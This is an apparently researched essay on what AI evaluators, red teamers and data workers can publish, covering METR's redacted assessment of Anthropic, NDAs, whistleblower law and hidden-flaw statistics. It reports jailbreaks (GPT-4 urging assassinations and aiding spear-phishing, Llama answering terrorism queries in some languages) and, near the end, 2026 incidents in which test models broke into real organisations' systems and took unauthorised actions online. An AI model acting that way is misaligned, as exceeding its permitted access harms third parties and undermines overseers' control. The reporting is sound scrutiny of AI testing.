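METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest test so far of what becomes public when evaluators work inside a company. METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the development of its next models. Anyone trying to judge how soon AI might do AI research without people needs an answer, and a few companies hold almost all the relevant data.

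The work took just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held around fifteen interviews. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for internal models, the computing power it used in each area of training, its analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts for a future model.

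METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was not very sure, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The main evidence that readers can inspect is Anthropic's adaptation of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1, which is barely any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. To explain the lower number, it suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than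 other companies' models.

So a reader who has only the index could reasonably arrive at an estimate well below two. METR had seen more than the index. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

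METR used its right to describe the gaps by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It states that this table and notes elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. However, METR could not describe some of the missing material clearly without revealing it. Readers can therefore learn roughly where evidence is missing, but cannot judge how strong it was.

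METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, and this finding may matter more than the estimate of the current speed. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, and this gap seems particularly serious. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to conclude from it. Readers therefore lose more by having to take METR's word for it than they would if the evidence were clear.

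This was not a trial of the October terms. METR started work two months before Anthropic announced them, and its report describes a right to redact *any* non-public information, which is much broader than a right limited to a few categories. It is hard to say whether the newer terms would have let METR publish more, because information about model architecture falls within one of the categories, and Anthropic's October announcement described information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

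### Two versions of the August risk report

METR also published its review of part of Anthropic's August risk report that day. In the report, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. Anthropic had released one version to the public and given METR a private one, and the two versions differed on this same question of research speed.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have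 been a more informative description than "less than two".

The public sentence was strictly accurate. If the best estimate is 1.97, then "not yet by a factor of 2" is true, but it would be equally true at 1.2. Readers couldn't tell whether the estimate was close to 2 or well below it, and they didn't know that Anthropic itself thought it might already have passed 2.

METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days after the review, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 securities filing (November 2026) that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

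Anthropic could have redacted the comparison, since the private wording was non-public, but METR was able to describe it. This suggests the company wasn't redacting mainly to avoid embarrassment. METR's earlier review of the corresponding section of the February risk report had also embarrassed Anthropic. METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate to support the company's conclusion that the risk was very low, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of other evidence that had since appeared. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the company had originally got wrong.

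### Would the evidence help competitors?

Anthropic's reason for the redactions in November deserves more sympathy than an ordinary claim of commercial secrecy. A detailed account of how the company had doubled its rate of progress would presumably help its rivals do the same. Anyone who fears that AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, as Amodei says he does, has a reason to want that account kept private.

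A company concerned about safety would remove exactly the same pages as one that cared only about its lead over OpenAI, so outsiders cannot tell from the redacted text which motive the company had.

METR's Ajeya Cotra had made the opposing case in September, writing in a personal capacity. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can form their own views. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but not that they had made the right calls on hard scientific questions. They could also more easily tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. People outside Anthropic cannot repeat an analysis if they cannot see its data. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made a related point about the October arrangement,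 saying that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Cotra wants competitors to read the evidence, and sees helping other developers as one of the benefits of publishing it. Companies find it legally and socially awkward to share detailed information in private, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, which are rarely detailed enough for others to copy the work.

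The two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different information. Cotra's examples are alignment training and monitoring, where a competitor that copies a good method becomes safer. METR's assessment was about the speed of research, where copying a good method helps a competitor move faster. Anthropic's argument is therefore about as strong for METR's assessment as it can be. It would be a much weaker reason to remove a monitoring failure from a report by Apollo, or a faulty deception test from one by Transluce.

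It is also weaker against readers who don't build AI. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing material (White, 2026). White accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

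A parliamentary committee will not train a rival model, but it could leak the report, and Anthropic may reasonably worry about that. However, the letter does not mention the option of letting members read the report in confidence. Mowshowitz, who was willing to accept the redactions if the alternative was no report at all, wants the US Congress to see the full version and backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

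### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

Some critics think that better redaction terms don't address the main problem. A month before the October terms appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. In accounting, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

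Anthropic's criteria are that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial test more easily than most auditors do, since companies normally pay for their own audits. The criteria don't address friendship, and METR's main safeguard there is to disclose it to readers. METR's record also helps, because in 2026 it publicly said that one Anthropic risk report had inadequate evidence and that another had understated the pace of research, criticisms a captured reviewer usually wouldn't make. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it wasn't trying to confirm an existing belief.

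Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot remove its examiners if it dislikes their report, because their power comes from the law, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Good publication terms protect an evaluator's current report but don't guarantee access for the next one. An evaluator that wants to return therefore has a reason to agree to the redactions the company wants.

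The main complaint about OpenAI is that evaluators can see too little. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. Transluce agrees that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, replied that the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models, and chose those that mattered most for assessing key safety claims.

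Limits on an evaluator's access can affect the public record more than redactions do. An evaluator knows when a client has removed a paragraph and can tell readers, but it doesn't know what was in a Slack channel it never saw. Transluce has promised to list the requests that OpenAI refuses, which partly solves this problem, but the list won't cover material that Transluce didn't think to request.

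OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks the programme is good news, because OpenAI did it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible, but that it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

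## What can red teamers and data workers not report?

METR negotiates with AI companies as an organisation, and it can publish a footnote when its terms put it at risk. A biologist who tests a model for ten hours a year and someone paid by the hour to rate chatbot answers don't have that leverage. They usually sign what the company or its contractor sends them.

### Signing up as a red teamer

OpenAI (2023) invited experts to join a standing network of paid red teamers. Members could still publish their own research, but they tested under an NDA, and OpenAI warned applicants that projects might stay confidential indefinitely. OpenAI said it had published many red-team findings in system cards and blog posts. It therefore chose which findings the public saw, as it does with outside evaluators, but red teamers had no separate report in which to point out what was missing.

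More recent agreements extend this secrecy to models already on sale. In August 2025, OpenAI opened a bounty programme for vetted biology red teamers to attack GPT-5, which it had released earlier that month (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that makes the model answer all five of OpenAI's biology safety questions in a new chat without triggering its moderation system. Both programmes had the same rule: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Applicants still had to sign an NDA when OpenAI moved the bounty to GPT-5.6.

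Keeping the prompts secret makes sense because a working jailbreak could help somebody make a biological weapon. The reason for keeping every communication secret is less clear. If a red teamer reports a working jailbreak and OpenAI does nothing about it for six months, the red teamer can't say so publicly, even without revealing the prompt.

### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

The best-known case of a red teamer falling out with a developer began in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when OpenAI gave some of its customers a preview of the model that became GPT-4. One of them was Nathan Labenz, who ran a company called Waymark. He was so impressed that he asked to join a safety review, and OpenAI added him to its red team.

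According to Labenz, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, the red team had about 30 members, only half of them active, and OpenAI gave them little guidance. He worked unpaid for two months, 80 hours a week. The early version of the model would do whatever the user wanted. When Labenz posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leading people in the field and named them. OpenAI later supplied a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but this version still failed to refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

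Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch but that the company did not have the model under control. He asked whether the company had set any conditions for release, but OpenAI wouldn't discuss that. He consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who suggested that he talk to OpenAI's board. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it.

Another red teamer told OpenAI about these conversations. The company invited Labenz to a video call, said it had heard he was talking to people outside OpenAI, and removed him from the team. The board member then wrote to him that she had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and that she would look into the matter internally.

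OpenAI does not seem to have given its own account of this in public, so the details come only from Labenz. By his account, the company had some grounds for complaint, because he had discussed an unreleased model with friends before he went to the board. But the board supervised OpenAI's management and needed to hear a tester's concerns about safety. Labenz doesn't describe any legal threat, which suggests that OpenAI could silence a red teamer's warnings by ending his access and telling the board member not to trust him.

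After his removal, Labenz considered going to a newspaper or a member of Congress but decided against it. He kept quiet partly because he didn't want to popularise criminal uses of the model, and partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. He told the story in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman.

Meanwhile, GPT-4 had gone on sale with a flaw that Labenz knew about. As a red teamer, he had written a prompt that made the model carry out spear-phishing, which is fraud aimed at one chosen target. The prompt worked on every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, and a subtler prompt worked on Turbo too. Labenz thought OpenAI could have fixed this cheaply. Yet for about eight months after the launch, he said nothing in public about a repeatable failure in a public product. By his own account, he was protecting a relationship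 as well as potential victims, which was enough to keep him quiet without a contract clause.

Other members of the team talked much sooner. Within weeks of the launch, Aviv Ovadya of Harvard argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* that this kind of testing had to go further. In April the Financial Times (2023) quoted a tester who had tried and failed to get GPT-4 to recommend conversion therapy. In the same article, another member, Dan Hendrycks, warned about plug-ins that let the model use outside services. OpenAI evidently tolerated a fair amount of criticism once the model was out. The red teamers' silence mattered most before the launch, when their findings could still have delayed it.

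### An unpublished government report

In October 2024, red teamers in the United States found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards of several AI products that companies had volunteered for testing. The full report has never been published because officials decided not to release it, not because of a client's NDA.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence first ran an online contest, open to any adult living in the United States, as part of a pilot by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The contest enrolled 457 people, who tried, for example, to make a meal planner give harmful advice. The 30 highest scorers formed the pool for a second, in-person exercise at a security conference, where two teams attacked products from four companies and tried to produce failures in six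 categories of risk. They also had to say whether NIST's own framework, which the categories came from, was useful to a red teamer.

The results are public only because WIRED reported on them in August 2025. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises that report. The targets included Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's video avatar generator. Llama gave out information about joining terrorist groups if the tester asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Testers also found that some of NIST's categories were too vague to apply.

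Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult even under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. One participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report never came out, but hinted at the reason only by giving the date, January 2025. The political explanation is plausible but depends on anonymous sources.

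The decision withheld more than a company would have had reason to hide. Synthesia and Meta might have preferred to keep their own failures quiet, but the criticism of NIST's framework would have embarrassed neither and would have helped everyone using the framework. Participants were still able to talk to a journalist, which is how the total and the Llama example became public. Kennedy and colleagues were more guarded, and their paper, a year after the event, still refers to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

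American officials did publish other work of this kind. In November 2025, NIST released *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), a report on its pilot that covers seven applications from five organisations and risks such as a chatbot revealing the ending of a television series. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a large contest to attack AI agents. Humane Intelligence ran another exercise with the government of Singapore in late 2024, on bias in nine countries and languages, and Kennedy and colleagues report that it supplied data for new benchmarks. The unpublished American report would have been just as useful to developers who want to check whether their own models fail in Marathi or Gujarati.

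### Whom does a data worker work for?

Unlike red teamers, data workers often don't know which company's model is misbehaving. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the American union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, describes one of the longer subcontracting chains. Google hires GlobalLogic to supply people who rate the output of its AI. GlobalLogic employs some of these raters itself and gets the rest from at least seven smaller firms, including Digitive and Cynet. A rater at Cynet is therefore two companies away from the engineers who could fix a problem.

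Confidentiality duties pass down these chains. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026), for example, require a subcontractor to apply OpenAI's safeguards to all its staff who handle confidential data. Vendors also add their own rules. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) quotes Appen, one of the largest vendors, telling workers not to discuss confidential information in any group or chat that Appen doesn't provide.

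Many vendors also hide the client. They advertise projects under nicknames, and a worker who accepts a task often has to sign an NDA. A project called "Spoofy Doo" on the vendor Telus's platform paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos that looked like security camera footage. Dias could not find out who the videos were for. Gig workers in Africa did tasks for Appen without knowing that the company was supplying a secret American military unit. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, has identified at least 30 suppliers of data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but workers mostly have to guess who their client is.

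This makes it hard to recognise a safety problem, let alone report one. Suppose a worker who draws boxes around people in video footage notices that the instructions leave out anyone in a wheelchair. The omission could be lethal if the footage is used to train a self-driving car, but only a nuisance if it is used to train a system for counting shoppers. The worker doesn't know what the footage is for, and can only tell a supervisor at the vendor. The vendor may not want to pass on a complaint about the client's instructions, especially if it depends on that client for business. SOMO found one data work firm that got 48% of its profits from a single technology company.

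### What data workers say about their NDAs

The largest body of testimony comes from *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) by Equidem, a labour rights group. Between August and October 2024, Equidem engaged with 116 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and interviewed 113 of them. Of these, 42 worked for Meta's contractors, 24 for ByteDance's and 17 for OpenAI's.

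Workers' refusals to be interviewed may be more informative than the interviews. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that 75 of the 105 workers Equidem approached in Colombia declined to speak, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya. Local organisers and union leaders told Equidem that NDAs were the reason. The organisers and leaders are well placed to know, but people also refuse interviews because they are busy or suspicious of strangers, and Equidem could not ask the workers who declined for their reasons.

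Those who did talk thought their NDAs covered almost everything. "I cannot share anything with my family," said a Kenyan labeller whose employer worked for Meta and OpenAI. Others were afraid to tell a therapist what they had seen. Equidem documented more than 60 cases of severe psychological harm. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), OpenAI replied that it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, and Meta said it required its contractors to provide trained support on site around the clock.

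GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) reaches similar conclusions. GIZ, the German government's development agency, commissioned the report from the Aapti Institute, which drew on 38 expert interviews, three regional consultations and existing literature. African participants said managers interpreted confidentiality clauses so broadly that workers couldn't discuss their distress even with colleagues. However, the report is only partly independent of Equidem's work. It cites Equidem's study and the article by Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee, and its list of experts includes Ephantus Kanyugi of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, whom their article also quotes.

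Researchers know less about data workers' conditions in the United States, so AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour. The union publicised the survey through social media and workers' own networks, so unhappy workers were probably more likely to answer. The survey provides percentages for pay, training and deadlines, but the evidence on NDAs comes from individual remarks, such as this complaint from a rater: "You can't give detail because of NDAs, which hurts resumes."

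### Have NDAs hidden model failures?

All three studies are mainly about working conditions. They give strong evidence that data workers keep quiet about stress, pay and disturbing material, partly because of NDAs. These workers may well also know of many model failures they haven't reported, but few such cases are documented.

The American survey contains most of these accounts. An evaluator at Cynet described a model that recommended ginkgo, a herbal supplement, for tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that causes involuntary movements. The evaluator called the advice "completely false". A GlobalLogic worker on a Google project wished the public knew how unreliable the models were. Neither gave enough detail for an outsider to identify the model or tell whether anyone had corrected it.

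The evidence of bad instructions is better. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that did not cover the range of answers in the daily work. Andrew Lauzon, another GlobalLogic rater and a union member, said that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Google's own model, Gemini, instead of doing research. The model's mistakes could then end up in the ratings meant to correct it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also cite a change that the news site TechCrunch uncovered in late 2024. Google had encouraged Gemini's raters to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for, but began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

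Conditions like these lead to poor labels. Almost half of the survey's respondents said that, at least several times a week, they got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Over half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. In Brazil, Dias found people fact-checking 40 posts an hour for Meta, through Appen, for about ten cents a post. The posts dealt with subjects as complicated as politics and floods. Under pressure and without proper guidelines, many workers turned to ChatGPT for the answers, so some of the human judgement Meta was paying for came from a chatbot. Dias learned this by joining the groups where workers help one another, though Appen's terms discourage that kind of conversation.

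All these cases became public, so none of them proves that an NDA kept a failure hidden. Nobody seems to have documented a case in which users came to harm after a data worker who knew of a specific failure stayed silent because of an NDA. A perfectly effective NDA would prevent anyone from finding such a case, but researchers have also mostly asked these workers about their jobs. A study that systematically asked them which model errors they had seen, and what happened after they reported them, would be fairly cheap to run.

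The NDA may matter less than the rating form. Some workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity they were frustrated that they could not give the nuanced feedback that would improve the tool. If a form offers only a score from one to five, the ginkgo answer is recorded as one low score among thousands, and even the developer may never learn what was wrong with it.

### Which laws override an NDA?

A contract cannot take away certain legal rights to report wrongdoing. The main laws differ a great deal in whom they protect.

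| Law | Who can rely on it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act |
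| Labor Code section 1102.5 (California) | Employees generally, including those of vendors | Suspected breaches of law | Public authorities, or people at the employer with power to act |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US) | Any individual, including contractors and consultants | Suspected breaches of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence |
| Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 21F-17 (US) | Any individual | Possible breaches of securities law | The commission |
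| Whistleblower directive (EU) | Employees, the self-employed, volunteers, and staff of contractors and suppliers | Breaches of listed areas of EU law, now including the AI Act | The organisation's own channel or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances |

SB 53 is the only one of these laws that California wrote specifically for AI. It goes further than ordinary whistleblower law by letting employees report a danger that isn't illegal, but only if the danger is catastrophic. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

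SB 53 does not protect contractors. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors, subcontractors and even unpaid advisers who worked on the risks of a model. Labenz might have qualified under that wording, but he would not under SB 53, and neither would a freelance red teamer in the biology bounty or a rater at Cynet. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators, so even an employee would struggle to use it in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals.

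Contractors in the United States must rely on more general laws. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets them disclose a trade secret to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The act gives them immunity from trade secret claims, but it is less clear whether it also protects them from a claim for breach of an NDA. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule does bar companies from using an NDA to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the commission. That would help a red teamer who believed a company had misled investors about a model's safety, but not one who had only found a jailbreak.

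Federal labour law separately allows most employees to discuss their pay and conditions, even if an NDA forbids it. It excludes independent contractors, who made up about a fifth of the workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. A rater employed by a vendor therefore has a firmer right to complain about deadlines than to describe a dangerous answer from the model.

The EU's rules are much broader. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including those who work under a supplier's contractors, and they cannot sign the protection away. They are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believe a report is necessary to reveal a breach. These protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the European AI Office already had an anonymous reporting channel. Someone who goes straight to the press is protected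 only in narrower cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities failed to act on an earlier report.

A labeller in Nairobi who works on a European product would have less certain protection. The directive doesn't restrict protection by nationality, but if a Kenyan vendor sued or dismissed the worker, they might need a Kenyan court to respect the directive.

Even in Europe, a report has to concern a breach of the law, and most findings from red teaming and data work don't. A rater in Dublin who saw the ginkgo answer could report it to the AI Office only by arguing that it pointed to a breach of the AI Act, and one false statement about a supplement probably would not be enough.

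## What does the field lose when findings are not shared?

Whistleblowing laws cover few of the things testers find, so most findings go only to the client. The client can fix its own product, but other developers may keep selling models with the same flaw, and other evaluators may spend weeks finding it again. If clients hold back bad results more often than good ones, the published results look better than the full set. Outsiders also can't check methods they have never seen or estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered.

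### Five evaluators and a hundred flaws

A hypothetical example quantifies some of these losses. Suppose five developers' models share 100 failure modes, although real flaws carry over from one model to another only some of the time. Each developer hires a different evaluator, and each evaluator independently has a 20% chance of finding any given flaw.

Each evaluator then finds about 20 flaws. Together the five find about 67 of the 100, because the chance that all five miss a given flaw is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

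If nobody shares findings, each developer can fix the 20 flaws its own evaluator reported, but it sells a model with the other 80. Others in the field already know about 47 of those 80 between them, which is more than twice as many as the developer's own evaluator reported. The remaining 33 are unknown to everyone.

Duplicated effort is a smaller loss. The evaluators make about 100 discoveries but find only 67 different flaws, so about 33 are repeats. An evaluator that knew what the others had found could have spent that time elsewhere. But some repetition is useful, because a second discovery helps show that a flaw is real and not a quirk of one test.

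The benefit of sharing depends on how much the evaluators differ. If all five work through the same public list of attacks, they may find the same 20 flaws, and pooling adds nothing. Pooling also finds fewer flaws when some are harder to find than others. Suppose each evaluator has a 35% chance of finding each flaw in the easier half and a 5% chance for each in the harder half. Each evaluator still finds about 20, but together they find only 56, and most of the flaws they miss are hard ones. A sixth evaluator with the same skills would mostly find easy flaws again. Someone who speaks Marathi, or who knows how a virology lab works, might find more of the hard ones.

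Pooling findings also makes a theft more harmful. A thief who steals one evaluator's notes gets 20 ways to break a model, but one who steals the pooled list gets 67, each of which works on five products until the developers fix it. The example supports giving findings to other developers much more clearly than it supports publishing them.

### How many flaws has nobody found?

The number of undiscovered flaws, 33, can be calculated only because the example started with 100. Real evaluators don't know the total. Ecologists have the same problem with the number of fish in a lake, and they use a method called capture–recapture to estimate it. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked.

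Two evaluators can estimate how many flaws a model has by comparing their findings. If each finds 20 flaws and 4 are on both lists, the second evaluator found a fifth of the first one's flaws. If it also found about a fifth of all the flaws, the total is about 20 × 20 / 4 = 100. Together the evaluators found 36 different flaws, so about 64 remain undiscovered.

The calculation needs the number of flaws that both evaluators found, and two separate totals don't provide it. Suppose each client announces that its evaluator found 20 flaws. If 16 of those were the same, the estimate would be 25 flaws in all, and the evaluators would have found nearly all of them. If only one was the same, the estimate would be 400. To count the matches, someone has to see both lists in enough detail to recognise that one evaluator's "spreadsheet trick" is the other's "table-cell bypass". When each list is confidential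 to a different client, there may be nobody who can see both.

Even when the overlap is known, the estimate can be badly wrong. Two evaluators who would have 4 flaws in common on average could easily have 2 or 6 by chance, and the estimate would then be 200 or 67.

A more worrying error occurs when some flaws are easier to find than others, because both evaluators tend to find the easy ones. With the mixture of easy and hard flaws above, they would have about 6.25 in common on average instead of 4. The formula then gives 20 × 20 / 6.25 = 64, when the true number is still 100. A developer relying on it would greatly underestimate how many flaws it had left to find.

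Dividing up the work causes the opposite error. A biology specialist's list of flaws and a hacking specialist's list may barely overlap even if each has found nearly every flaw in their own field, so the estimate of total flaws is much too high. With three or more lists, statisticians can partly correct for these problems, but they need to know which evaluators found which flaws.

### How accurate reports can mislead

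Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published report is true. For example, half of 40 evaluations might be unfavourable to the developer. If clients agree to publish 90% of the favourable evaluations and 30% of the unfavourable ones, readers see 18 favourable reports and 6 unfavourable ones. Only 25% of the published reports are unfavourable, compared with 50% of all the evaluations.

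More testing wouldn't help. If there were 400 evaluations and publication rates stayed the same, the share would still be 25%, and readers would probably trust it more because it would be based on more reports.

It would help to know how many evaluations took place. A reader who knew there had been 40 would realise that 16 were missing. If all 16 were favourable, the true share of bad results would be 6 in 40, or 15%. If none were, it would be 22 in 40, or 55%. The range is wide, but the reader would at least know not to rely on the 25%.

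The 90% and 30% figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real rates for AI evaluations. The real rates may be closer together, since METR has published many unflattering results after review by OpenAI. Medicine has much better evidence, because researchers were eventually able to compare the drug trials that companies published with those they had not.

### What happened when three states narrowed NDAs

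Evidence that NDAs hold back bad news in particular comes from ordinary workplaces. From 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws that stopped firms from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct at work. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) uses millions of reviews on Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers, to examine what people wrote after the laws passed. It also compares industries where NDAs are common with those where they are rarer.

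After the laws passed, reviews became more negative, especially in industries with more NDAs. *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), from the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works, reports that the average employer rating fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more in the "Cons" field and no more in the "Pros" field. Before the laws, reviewers had apparently been holding back criticism rather than opinions in general.

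Ratings fell mostly at firms that already had low ones, so the gap between good and bad employers widened. Sockin and colleagues argue that broad NDAs therefore harm both job seekers and better employers, who find it harder to stand out.

The laws changed NDAs but also strengthened protection against retaliation for workers who spoke out, as Sockin and colleagues noted in a working paper. The comparison between industries suggests that the NDAs mattered, but it can't fully separate the effects of the two changes, because workers in industries with many NDAs may also have had more reason to fear retaliation.

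A 2022 draft by Sockin and colleagues also found that complaints to federal agencies about work rose, so the change wasn't limited to what people wrote online. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states weakened NDAs about misconduct, the affected firms got more press coverage than other firms, and its tone was significantly more negative. The increase was mostly in articles about legal issues and corporate social responsibility, and mostly at large, well-known firms. Both studies rely on changes in state law, so they aren't entirely independent evidence.

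The direction of the effect probably carries over to AI testing, but the 6% and the 24% don't. The laws freed workers to talk about illegal behaviour, and most flaws in AI models aren't illegal. A Glassdoor reviewer can write anonymously and may already have left the job, whereas an evaluator signs its report and usually wants access to the developer's next model. The evaluator might therefore stay cautious even under a looser contract. Nathan Labenz, for example, kept quiet about GPT-4 partly to protect his relationship with OpenAI. Publishing a working jailbreak is also riskier than publishing a complaint about a manager.

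The point about better employers may apply best to AI safety testing. A developer that has spent heavily on safeguards gains little from them commercially if customers can't see how often its rivals' safeguards fail.

### Break-ins during the tests of 2026

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Many of these cases happened because all four developers used a testing company called Irregular, and some of its simulated networks had a live internet connection by mistake. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, so when Claude reached a real company's systems, it usually treated them as part of the exercise.

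OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face by a different route, out of a test environment that OpenAI ran itself.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one incident | January | August | September |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google | May | End of July | By 18 September, after a press report |
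| Meta | Reportedly May | Late July | Early August, after a press report |
| OpenAI, in Irregular's tests | Reportedly May | Late July | By 7 August |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 to 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |

Most of the dates for Anthropic come from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and those for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The May dates for Meta and OpenAI are less certain because their source, Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), puts all the Irregular incidents in May, although Anthropic's began earlier.

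The table leaves out a case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute's testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and the model then took unauthorised actions online.

In the Irregular cases, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the break-ins, so an NDA can't explain it. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident and about three months to find the earliest of the others, then published all three incidents within a week. It says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July.

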